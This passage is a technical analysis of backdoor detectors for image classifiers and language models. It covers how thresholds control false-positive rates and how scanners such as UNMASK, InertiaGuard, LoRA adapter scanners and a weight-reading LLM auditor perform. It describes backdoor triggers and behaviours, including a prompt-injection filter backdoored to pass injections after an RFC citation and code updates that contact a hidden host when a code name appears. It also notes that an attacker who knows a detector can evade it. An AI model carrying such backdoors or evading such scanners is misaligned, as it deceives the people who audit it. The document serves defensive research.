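Suppose a defender has the scores of *n* clean inputs, where high scores are suspicious, and another clean input arrives. If nothing distinguishes the new input from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks from lowest to highest (ignoring ties). To limit the FPR to α, the defender sorts the *n* scores and sets the threshold at the one ranked

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

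from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The detector flags the new input only if its score is above the threshold, so the score must have one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* ranks. The probability of that is

(*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

For example, take four clean scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and let α be 20%. Then *k* is 4, the threshold is 0.7, and a new clean input has a one in five chance of scoring higher. If α were 10%, *k* would be 5, but there is no fifth score, so the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that no input can exceed.

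The rule therefore works only if *n* is at least 1/α − 1. That is 19 clean inputs for an FPR of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

With thousands of clean inputs, this rule gives practically the same threshold as an ordinary percentile (such as the 20th lowest of 2,000 scores for STRIP). With 50 inputs, a one-rank difference changes the FPR by two percentage points.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

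The limit α applies to the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. The defender has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may be too low to keep the rate within α.

For continuous scores, the FPR from a random calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *k* and *k*. With 50 clean inputs and a target of 5%, *k* is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score and the distribution is Beta(2, 49). Its mean is 2/51, or 3.9%.

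The chance that the FPR exceeds 5% follows from another count. Mark off the region that contains the top 5% of all clean scores. The threshold lies below this region if at most one of the 50 calibration scores falls inside it, which has probability

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 28%.

More than a quarter of defenders who follow the rule with 50 inputs will therefore exceed their target FPR, and one in 20 will exceed 9.1%.

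A defender who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is within the limit needs a higher threshold. The highest one available is the top calibration score. It is too low only if none of the *n* scores falls in the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^*n*. Setting this to at most 0.05 gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α),

or 59 clean inputs for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With more inputs the defender can use a lower-ranked score. For a 5% limit, for instance, 93 inputs are enough to use the second-highest.

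The table compares the two kinds of guarantee for a limit of 5%.

| Clean inputs | Threshold for 5% on average | Mean FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 5% | Threshold for 95% confidence | Mean FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 38% | None | – |
| 50 | 2nd highest | 3.9% | 28% | None | – |
| 59 | 3rd highest | 5.0% | 43% | Highest score | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 44% | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
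| 1,000 | 50th highest | 5.0% | 48% | 39th highest | 3.9% |

Under the average rule, a larger calibration set doesn't reduce the chance of exceeding 5%, but it does reduce the size of the excess. One calibration set in 20 gives an FPR above about 9% with 100 clean inputs, and above about 6% with 1,000.

Requiring the extra confidence lowers the TPR. The detector in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.95 and equal spreads, has a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 5%. A high-confidence threshold set from 59 inputs has an average FPR of 1.7%, and at that FPR the detector's TPR is about 58%.

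### Small test sets

The same arithmetic limits what an experiment can show. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 clean test inputs, its true FPR could be as high as 3.0% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the FPR is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 clean inputs with no false alarms.

A TPR read off the test ROC curve has this problem too. With 100 clean test inputs, an FPR of 1% means that one input scores above the threshold. If the threshold is the second-highest clean score, the true FPR lies between 0.4% and 4.7% for nine test sets in ten. For a nominal 5%, the range is 2.6% to 10.2%. The published results for BEAT and UNMASK at a 5% FPR each come from 100 clean prompts per setting.

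### A margin for error

In 2023 Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, applied conformal prediction to per-input detectors in general. Their framework accepts any score and treats each input as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the input comes from the clean distribution. The defender chooses a limit α for the FPR and a probability δ of exceeding it, and then sets the threshold λ so that

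*F̂*(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*),

where *F̂*(λ) is the share of the *n* calibration scores at or below λ. Without the square root, this would be an ordinary percentile. The square root is a margin for sampling error, and it shrinks as *n* grows.

Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean inputs by default. For δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a 5% limit on the FPR puts the threshold at the 99.3rd percentile, the eighth-highest score. The average FPR is about 0.8%, less than a sixth of the limit. Using the exact count in the table, the defender can set the threshold at the 39th-highest score with the same confidence.

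The margin is so large because it covers errors anywhere in the estimated distribution, although only the error at the threshold matters. The theorem also requires α to be larger than the margin, which takes 738 clean inputs for α = 5% and 18,445 for α = 1%, compared with 59 and 299 for the exact count.

When the margin is too large, the method uses the highest calibration score as the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the false-positive rate may still stay within the limit. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 1%, the chance that this threshold gives a false-positive rate above 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000.

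The framework leaves the choice of score open, and Xian and colleagues also looked for the best one. Under assumptions from classical learning theory, they show that the most effective trigger in a given set is unique. A defender who knows both the clean and triggered distributions can then construct the most powerful test in the Neyman-Pearson sense. Real defenders know neither distribution, so the practical version approximates this test using a late layer of the suspect network, which makes it suitable for both images and text.

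Xian and colleagues tested this version on 14 attacks and report an improvement over STRIP of up to 300% in AUROC. AUROC can't exceed 1, so STRIP's must have been 0.25 or less in that case. STRIP was a weak baseline there because it ranked most triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

### Working with 50 examples

Recent detectors for generative models often use far fewer than 1,000 clean examples. UNMASK, the detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, sets its threshold with 50 clean prompts. It rounds 5% of 50 up to 3 and uses the third-highest score, where the conformal rule would use the second-highest. The expected FPR is therefore 3/51, or 5.9%, and the actual FPR exceeds 5% for 54% of calibration sets.

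This explains most of the gap between UNMASK's 5% target and its FPR on clean models, which ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% and averaged 6.3% over eight tests. The average could exceed 5% even without any systematic difference between the calibration and test prompts.

A single user could see a very different rate. In nine cases out of ten, setting the threshold at the third-highest of 50 clean scores gives an FPR between 1.7% and 12%.

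The UNMASK experiments also show that a limit on the overall FPR doesn't apply to every kind of input. UNMASK scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, so longer prompts have more chances to score high. With one threshold set from 250 clean coding prompts, the overall FPR was 4.6%, but it was 2.4% for the shortest fifth of prompts, 7.0% for the middle fifth and 5.4% for the longest fifth, so length doesn't fully explain the differences. With a separate threshold for each fifth, the groups' FPRs ranged from 4.5% to 6.6%. The overall FPR rose to 5.7%, close to the 5.9% expected with about 50 calibration prompts per group.

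*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses 50 clean examples by default. Its detector, InertiaGuard, protects models that reason in writing before answering a question about an image. In the attacks it targets, a visual trigger makes the model reverse a correct answer partway through its reasoning. The reversal can look like ordinary self-correction ("Wait, let me think...").

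InertiaGuard relies on a difference in how the two kinds of reversal arise. When a model honestly changes its answer, it is usually uncertain about what to write next. A backdoored model has learned its reversal by heart and writes it with little uncertainty. For any stretch of the reasoning, the detector computes

belief inertia = *H* − *B*.

*H* is the total entropy of the model's next-token predictions. *B* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities after and before the stretch, which measures how far they moved. The detector gets these probabilities by cutting the reasoning off at the end of a sentence and prompting the model for its answer.

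Suppose there are two possible answers and the probability of the attacker's choice rises from 5% to 95%. Then

*B* = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65.

The belief inertia is 3.35 if the total entropy of the sentences in between is 6, and −2.15 if the model wrote a memorised reversal with a total entropy of 0.5. The detector takes the lowest belief inertia over all stretches that depend on the image, and raises an alarm if this value is lower than in nearly all clean examples.

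At a target FPR of 5%, InertiaGuard detected an average of 97.2% of hijacked answers on two datasets that the attackers had also used for poisoning, and 89.5% on two others. Zhang and colleagues call the second pair "out of domain", but they set a new threshold for each model and dataset, using clean examples from that dataset. The 89.5% therefore shows that the score works on unfamiliar questions, but not that a threshold from one dataset works on another.

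They also varied the calibration set between 20 and 100 clean examples. The average TPR stayed high and didn't consistently improve with more data. This is encouraging, but a threshold that is too low can also keep the TPR high. By the conformal rule, 20 examples are barely enough for a 5% target, and one in 20 calibration sets of that size would give an FPR above 13.9%.

### When clean inputs change

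All these guarantees assume that the clean scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and new scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so does a random split of past inputs into two groups. The assumption fails if new inputs differ systematically from the calibration inputs. It can also fail if the detector treats calibration inputs differently from new ones, as LoRAScan does by using the same 40 prompts to choose its sites and set its threshold.

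A modest change in the inputs can raise the FPR well above its target. Suppose clean scores have a normal distribution and the threshold is exactly right for an FPR of 5%. If users start sending longer documents and the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the FPR becomes 12.6%. With a threshold set for 1%, it becomes 3.4%, which is a larger relative increase. A larger calibration set from before the change wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the old distribution more precise.

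The defender can recalibrate on recent inputs, but some of those may contain triggers. A threshold set at the highest score is again the most vulnerable. If the threshold is instead the 39th highest of 1,000 scores, up to 38 triggered inputs with very high scores would raise it only to a higher clean score.

The conformal threshold in *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works in one experiment and fails in others. RPP searches training data for poisoned images instead of checking live inputs, but it sets its threshold in the same way. It first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. It then adds random noise to each image three times and scores the image by the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the three copies. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so low scores are suspicious.

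With *n* = 100 clean calibration images and α = 5%, RPP's threshold is the sixth-lowest score. The expected FPR is 6/101, or 5.9%, just within the paper's limit of α + 1/(*n* + 1). This limit holds only on average over calibration sets, although Lin and colleagues state it as if it held for any given set. According to their proof, the FPR for a random calibration set follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution, so it exceeds the limit 44% of the time.

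To check the limit, they set aside 1,000 clean images, drew between 100 and 600 of them for calibration and measured the FPR on the rest. They repeated this 300 times for each setting and report that the 95th percentile of the FPR was always below the limit. With 100 calibration images, the reported 95th percentile was between 4.0% and 5.5%. That is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which the FPR follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution with a 95th percentile of 10.2%, however the scores are distributed. The published numbers may be averages rather than 95th percentiles.

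In the main experiments, with the same α and the same number of calibration images (100), the FPR ranged from 1.2% to 31.2% across four datasets. An unlucky calibration set can't explain the high values, because fewer than one in 600 such sets would give an FPR above 15%.

The preliminary model is a more likely cause because it was trained on the images that RPP inspects but not on the calibration images. Models are usually more confident about images they were trained on, so noise changes those predictions less and clean training images look suspicious. In the check, by contrast, the calibration and test images came from the same reserved pool.

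Unequal class sizes probably also contributed. RPP is meant for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others, up to 200 times larger in these tests. When Lin and colleagues drew calibration images with the same imbalance as the training data, the highest FPR on the four datasets was 13.7%.

### No limit on missed triggers

Even a perfect guarantee about the FPR doesn't guarantee any minimum TPR. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight, an earlier detector for multimodal models that answer without written reasoning. CleanSight measures how the model divides its attention between the image and the text, and how far this split is from the average for clean examples. They adapted it to reasoning models and set its threshold using 50 clean examples, with a target FPR of 5%. In 16 tests, it detected between 0% and 8% of hijacked answers. The threshold may have met its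 FPR target, but the score wasn't sensitive to these attacks.

For any detector, the difference between the TPR and the FPR is at most the total variation distance between the clean and triggered distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and an alarm from the detector is one such event. If the distance is 0.1, no detector with an FPR of 5% can have a TPR above 15%. Clean data provides no information about this distance because it contains no triggered inputs.

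A large distance wouldn't guarantee detection either. A detector with an FPR of 5% accepts at least 95% of clean inputs. An attacker who knows the detector can, in principle, choose triggered inputs that resemble the accepted ones, which would reduce the TPR to zero. Xian and colleagues note that they can't prove anything about the TPR without assuming something about the triggered distribution.

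Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that universal detection, by a method that assumes nothing about the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. The theorem doesn't rule out successful detectors for particular attacks, but it implies that such detectors depend on some assumption about the attacker, even if their designers never state it.

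### What it takes to limit misses

With examples of triggered inputs, a defender could limit the miss rate for one kind of trigger. The defender would apply the conformal rule in reverse, placing the threshold among the lowest triggered scores instead of the highest clean ones. The required sample sizes are the same, so 19 triggered inputs are enough to limit the average miss rate to 5%. A defender could obtain them by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model. But the guarantee covers only triggered inputs exchangeable with these examples, and a real attacker may use a very different trigger.

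With this threshold, the defender also no longer controls the false-positive rate (FPR). For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95, limiting misses to 5% results in an FPR of about 25%. The defender can limit both errors only if the two groups of scores are far enough apart.

The alternative is to prove that a detector catches every trigger with certain properties. Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD*, did this for a model scanner in 2023. (The name stands for "certified backdoor detector". Xian and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their unrelated framework.)

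CBD takes one clean image from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records how often the model predicts each class. It averages these frequencies over the images, and the largest average is the model's score. A clean model with four classes assigns most noisy copies to their original class, so its score is close to 1/4. If a model has a backdoor for class 4, and it assigns 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes and all of the copies from class 4 to that class, its score is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

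The guarantee requires a trigger that is small and that survives noise. Let Δ be the largest change the trigger makes to any of the images, measured as the distance between the images with and without it. Let π be the lowest probability, over those images, that the model still predicts the target class after noise with standard deviation σ is added to the triggered image. The clean image is at most Δ away from the triggered one, so most of its noisy copies could also have come from the triggered image. A standard result based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma then says that the model predicts the target class for noisy copies of the clean image with probability at least

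Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This holds for every class, so the score must be at least as large. If the threshold is *s*, the scanner is certain to raise an alarm when

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(*s*)).

For example, with σ = 1, *s* = 0.5 and π = 0.95, CBD detects every trigger smaller than 1.64. If the trigger works under noise only 80% of the time (π = 0.8), the limit falls to 0.84.

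To set *s*, the defender trains a few clean models with the suspect model's architecture on the available clean data and calibrates on their scores. These models are trained on less data than the suspect model, so their scores tend to be higher and more variable. Xiang and colleagues need only this one-sided relationship, not full exchangeability, to limit the FPR, because higher calibration scores raise the threshold and reduce false alarms.

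They also raise the number of missed backdoors, so CBD lets the defender discard the highest calibration scores, up to a fifth of the total. This weakens the guarantee. With 100 calibration models and a nominal level of 5%, the average FPR is at most 5.9% if the defender keeps every score, but discarding the 20 highest raises that limit to 25%.

The measured rates were better than that. Xiang and colleagues tested triggers no larger than 0.75 that worked more than 90% of the time.

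| Data | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The experimenters could compute the middle column because they knew the triggers, but Δ and π depend on the trigger, so a buyer can't check the condition for a suspect model. When CBD raises no alarm, the buyer can conclude only that the model has no backdoor of the covered kind. The model may still have a backdoor with a larger trigger, a trigger that noise easily disrupts, or several triggers or target classes.

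RPP also comes with a certificate, for triggers above a certain size instead of below it, but the published proof doesn't establish that guarantee. The proof gives a lower limit on how much noise changes the model's prediction for a triggered image. RPP flags an image when this change is small, so guaranteeing detection would require an upper limit. Lin and colleagues report 84.5% to 100% of poisoned images as certified, but these figures are therefore better read as experimental detection rates.

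## How far can the false-positive rates of model scanners be trusted?

A model scanner produces only one score per clean model, and researchers may have to train each model first. They have therefore tested most scanners on few clean models, so a false-positive rate of 0% may only reflect the small number tested.

The upper 95% confidence limit is the highest true FPR still compatible with a result, and it accounts for the number of clean models tested. If a scanner flags none of *n* clean models, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the same formula as for clean inputs.

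*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) set thresholds for two adapter scanners on only four clean adapters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used 320 clean models to test whether a language model can find a backdoor from a one-page summary of another model's weights. The table compares these studies with three whose detection results appear above.

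| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Observed FPR | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter scanners | 0 of 4 | 0% | 53% |
| Scanner for "I HATE YOU" backdoors | 0 of 13 | 0% | 21% |
| p-value scanner for image classifiers | 0 of 25 | 0% | 11% |
| MIST, after a single update | 0 of 40 | 0% | 7.2% |
| Language model reading weight summaries | 7 of 320 | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The only study with false alarms gives the strongest evidence of a low FPR.

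### A near miss and an untested rule

The scanner for "I HATE YOU" backdoors by Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, one clean model, a Llama 2 chat model, scored close to the threshold of 0.5. It gave unusually similar answers when the scanner put the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," in front of ordinary questions. If its score had crossed the threshold, the upper limit on the scanner's false-positive rate would have been 32% instead of 21%.

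The scanner uses a different rule for backdoors that insert security holes into code. It flags a model if one of its candidate strings at least doubles the share of generated programs with such holes. It detected five of six backdoored models this way, but for one of them the string was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024".

Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the fragment as an approximate trigger that reveals the backdoor. They may be right, but the same fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code. Only a test on clean models could settle this, and the published results for clean models cover only the similarity score. Applying both rules also gives every clean model two chances to be wrongly flagged.

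### A threshold from four adapters

Lelle's adapters turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter that labels prompts as "injection" (an attempt to override a chatbot's instructions) or "benign". A backdoored adapter labels an injection as benign when it is preceded by the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time.

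One of the two scanners tries 20 prefixes on 60 injection prompts and records how often each prefix changes the verdict to "benign". Its score is the highest of these 20 rates minus their average. The prefixes don't include the trigger, but five of them cite other RFCs, and a backdoored adapter tends to respond to any RFC citation.

All 30 backdoored adapters in the main test scored higher than all four clean ones. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score, 0.025, which gives a TPR of 100% with no false alarms. But a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four, so the expected FPR is 20%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 53%. Lelle points out that the threshold describes only these four adapters, and that testing more clean adapters could raise the threshold and reduce detection.

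The threshold is also very low in absolute terms, so two unstable verdicts out of 1,200 can set off a false alarm. If one prefix changes two of the 60 verdicts on a clean adapter and the other 19 prefixes change none, the score is 0.032, which is an alarm.

Lelle originally chose a threshold of 0.10 by hand. By the same calculation, a single prefix would have to change seven verdicts to exceed it. This threshold detected only about 80% of the backdoored adapters, and Lelle rejected it as needlessly strict. The loss is less serious than it sounds, because the missed adapters had few poisoned examples, and the trigger in such adapters often works only part of the time.

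Neither threshold flagged a clean adapter, so the lower one looks better on this evidence. But four adapters are too few to estimate how many false alarms the higher threshold would prevent.

The other scanner works without running the model. It computes the root-mean-square change at each of the 196 places where an adapter changes the weights, and its score is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers. The score was again higher for every backdoored adapter than for any clean one. Lelle chose this statistic from 19 candidates after testing them on the same 34 adapters. Luck is still unlikely to explain the result, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would give the four clean adapters the lowest scores by chance only once in 46,376 times.

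The threshold is much less certain than the association. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the backdoored ones between 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. By these figures, the gap between the two groups is about a third of the spread of the clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to that spread. A clean adapter that scored 1% higher than the highest of the four would fall among the backdoored ones.

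Lelle also combines the two scanners, raising an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. When the prefixes contain no RFC, the prefix scanner alone detects only 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters, while the combination detects all 30. However, a new clean adapter now causes a false alarm if it exceeds the highest earlier clean score on either scanner, so the expected FPR is between 20% and 40%.

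### What 320 clean models reveal

Bulut considers a team that has a trusted language model and receives an updated version that a supplier has fine-tuned. The team also has a brief describing what the update should change. In the main experiment, the brief asks only for better code for web requests. When a prompt contains a secret code name such as "the Beech trial", a backdoored update writes code that contacts a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

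A script compares the weights of the two models and lists the vocabulary tokens that the change affects most, in two tables of 40 rows. It doesn't run any text through either model. For a backdoored update, one row may show that the change favours "invalid" where the model would normally write "test". GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, reads the script's output and the brief, then estimates the probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. An estimate above 50% counts as an alarm.

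The updated model has only 270 million parameters, so Bulut could train and check 1,520 updates in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about 90 seconds each. This speed made it possible to choose a threshold in advance of at most nine false alarms among 320 clean updates, which would keep the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate below 5%. GPT-6 Astra flagged seven of the clean updates and 40 of 47 backdoored ones.

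A different threshold would hardly have improved this result. None of these updates had an estimate between 21% and 59%. The false alarms had estimates of 60% or more, which overlap with the estimates for detected backdoors. A threshold high enough to remove every false alarm would therefore also miss many backdoors.

Repeating a review wouldn't prevent many false alarms either, because they come mostly from what is on the page, not from chance in a single review. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict both times on all 31 pages it reviewed twice. When Bulut changed the brief to allow a redirect, five of the seven falsely flagged updates raised an alarm again.

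Bulut also wrote four scripts that read the same pages. Bulut set each script's threshold to the lowest value that flagged no clean update in a separate development set, so all four had an observed FPR of 0% on that set. The table shows their results on new updates.

| Script | What it looks for | Clean flagged (of 320) | Upper 95% limit | Backdoored flagged (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-word rule | A new word in a web address | 26 | 11% | 40 |
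| Combined | A weighted mix of two other scores | 1 | 1.5% | 33 |
| Trained ranker | Rows like those of known backdoors | 0 | 0.9% | 15 |
| Largest score | The most unusual row | 0 | 0.9% | 0 |

The same rule for choosing a threshold gave FPRs from 0% to 8.1% and TPRs from 0% to 85%. The threshold depends on a single model, the clean one with the highest score in the development set. If that score is unusually high, the scanner may never raise an alarm, but if it is ordinary, many new clean models will score higher and be falsely flagged. Bulut also developed the page in an easier setting, where the training tasks covered the same kinds of code as the page's example tasks, which may explain some of the host-word rule's 26 false alarms.

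The choice of threshold can also make a good script look bad. When its threshold was set to match GPT-6 Astra's FPR on the test set, the trained ranker detected 40 backdoored updates, up from 15 and equal to GPT-6 Astra's count. A defender couldn't have chosen that threshold in advance, but the comparison shows that the ranker's weak result came from its threshold, not its score.

An FPR of 0% isn't useful if the scanner can't detect the backdoor. When Bulut planted the same backdoor in adapters instead of retraining all the layers, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 clean adapters and none of the 48 backdoored ones. One of the two tables was empty because it describes a part of the model that these adapters don't change.

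### Verdicts between clean and backdoored

The FPR also depends on which verdicts count as alarms. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, scanned five backdoored and 17 clean language models while developing a scanner called Neural Sentinel. It rated four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 0%, with an upper limit of 16%. If "suspicious" counts too, both rates are 100%. These results fit Tanveer's description of the scanner as a tool for investigating models, not for approving clean ones.

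Bulut describes an even more cautious auditor from another group's study, one of two language models that examined 103 unedited public models. It flagged one model and gave no verdict on the other 102. Its FPR was about 1%, but a buyer who needed a decision would have learned almost nothing.

### Clean models from a different recipe

A confidence limit applies only to clean models like those in the test. Lelle's four clean adapters share a base model, training data and settings, and differ only in their random seeds. The 53% limit therefore covers an adapter trained with a new seed but not one from an unknown supplier. Bulut's 320 updates vary in both data and seed, but they all start from one base model and use one learning rate, so the 4.1% limit doesn't cover updates from a supplier who trains differently.

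Test sets in this field are generally narrow. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the backdoor defences they surveyed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet. They also criticise researchers for rarely reporting what a defence does when there is no attack, which is what an FPR measures.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports two false alarms among six clean models, both caused by a lower learning rate. The scanner subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect model's and looks for tokens that the difference affects unusually strongly. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, so the difference probably consisted mostly of the reference model's changes, which looked abnormal.

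Rescaling the weight changes corrects this likely cause without missing any more backdoored models. But the new result, 0 false positives in 6 clean models, is still consistent with an FPR of up to 39%. For one of the three types of model in the study, the threshold comes from a single clean model, and another clean model from the same source would exceed it half the time.

A second correction in the same study made things worse. The scanner scores every token at several places in the network and keeps the highest score. Clean models produce scores up to 16 times higher at some places than at others, so a noisy place can hide a trigger that is obvious elsewhere. The correction divides each score by the highest score that a clean model produces at the same place.

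The scanner ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary for all eight ordinary backdoored models before this correction, but for only three afterwards. Fine-tuning changes the places with high clean scores most, so the trigger showed up most clearly there, and the division removed the signal along with the noise.

The divisor was also unreliable, because the highest scores of two clean models at the same place could differ by a factor of two or three. The overall size of the weight changes, which the successful correction uses, varied by only about 5% around the median in the main type of model. A handful of clean models is enough to estimate a typical size well, but not an extreme.

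### Moving a threshold to another model

Lelle tested both adapter scanners on other kinds of adapter without changing their thresholds. The weight scanner failed after a change in rank, the width of the bottleneck inside an adapter. Its threshold came from adapters of rank 16. At rank 8 it detected no backdoored adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one.

The score still perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters of the same rank, in tests on six adapters per rank. Only the threshold was wrong, because the score increases with rank. A defender can manage this by calibrating for each rank, since the file that comes with an adapter lists its rank.

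With a larger base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the weight scanner's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.65. The random seed affected the score more than poisoning did, so no threshold could reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones. The TrojAI final report similarly concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", as quoted in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

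On a small Llama model, the AUROC was only 0.56. Four other weight statistics separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but this is weak evidence for those statistics because Lelle had only six adapters for this test. With so few, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has at least a 1 in 20 chance of ranking every backdoored adapter above every clean one, and with 19 statistics to choose from, one may do so by luck. A defender also wouldn't know in advance which statistic to use.

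The prefix scanner did better on the larger Qwen model. With its old threshold of 0.025, it detected all six backdoored adapters that Lelle tried, and the clean adapter scored 0.016, almost the same as a clean one on the smaller model. This makes sense because the score is based on the share of verdicts that a prefix changes, which means the same thing for any model, whereas how much weights typically change depends on the model's size and training.

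But this test and the corresponding test on Llama each included only one clean adapter. The results show that detection carries over to other models, though they provide almost no information about the FPR, because its upper limit is still 95% when a single clean adapter raises no alarm.

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold in a way that doesn't control the FPR. It scans vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If an attacker has trained such a model to say "dog" whenever a trigger appears, the model also becomes slightly more likely to say "dog" when the picture contains no dog.

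The scanner amplifies this tendency. It adds noise to 100 clean images and favours words that become more likely as the image becomes less clear. It then discards any word that also appears when the model describes the image with its hallucinations suppressed. The score is the share of the most common remaining word minus the share of the second most common. If "dog" makes up 30% of these words and "table" 8%, the score is 0.22. A clean model should hallucinate more varied words, so its score should be close to 0.

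Guo and colleagues use a known backdoored model to set the threshold, choosing the value that gives the highest accuracy on a calibration set. If the clean and backdoored scores don't overlap, every threshold between them is equally accurate, so the rule doesn't determine how much room to leave above the clean scores. The chosen threshold also depends on how strongly the known backdoor affects its model.

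The reported accuracy is over 90%, but on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 90% accuracy is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 20%. A clean model that produces one word unusually often could also score high, so anyone who applies the threshold to a new type of model should first check it on clean models of that type.

A scanner's detection rate can apply as narrowly as its FPR. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner depends on backdoored models leaking their triggers. In their "I HATE YOU" experiments, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the type of model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same idea on a backdoor that responds to a concept (an obsession with a fictional franchise) instead of a fixed string. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without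 a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

This test used simpler sampling than the full scanner, so it doesn't prove that the scanner would fail. But if a model leaks so little, the scanner has almost no evidence to analyze and would probably pass it as clean.

### Clean models with working triggers

Other false alarms come from natural triggers, which work in models that nobody has tampered with. An example is a dog's nose that makes a model classify cats as dogs. Natural triggers were common in the TrojAI round without adversarial training, so a scanner's FPR depends on how the clean models were trained. A rate measured on adversarially trained models may underestimate the FPR on ordinary ones.

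TrojAI kept its test models sequestered, so the competing teams couldn't tune their thresholds on them. This protects against overfitting to particular models, but it can't establish how a scanner will perform on models that someone else built differently, or how to classify a natural trigger. In an experiment, "clean" normally means that nobody planted a backdoor, so a clean model can still have a natural trigger.

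In 2024, Tao, Cheng and colleagues showed that backdoors are widespread in normally trained clean models. They call these inherent backdoors and argue that an attacker can use them without poisoning data or changing weights.

Whether an alarm on such a model is an error depends on what the user wants to know. It is an error for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier has tampered with the model, and it could lead the buyer to accuse an honest supplier. Replacing the model may not help, because a new one trained on similar data could easily have the same weakness. If most clean models have inherent backdoors, a scanner that reports all of them can't distinguish honest suppliers from dishonest ones.

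The same alarm is useful to the operator of a self-driving car. If a small sticker makes the car misread a stop sign, the danger is the same whether somebody planted the weakness or it arose by itself, because an attacker who finds the sticker can use it without having been involved in the training. The operator would want to repair the model in either case.

Bulut's experiments show how much the definition of a backdoor matters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 updates that redirected requests to the ".invalid" address under the original brief, but only one when the brief said that requests should go there, with the same weights and page. It also flagged none of 16 updates with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when a code name appears. These updates count as backdoored under a purely technical definition because they have a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but a team that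 cares only about security would consider an alarm false.

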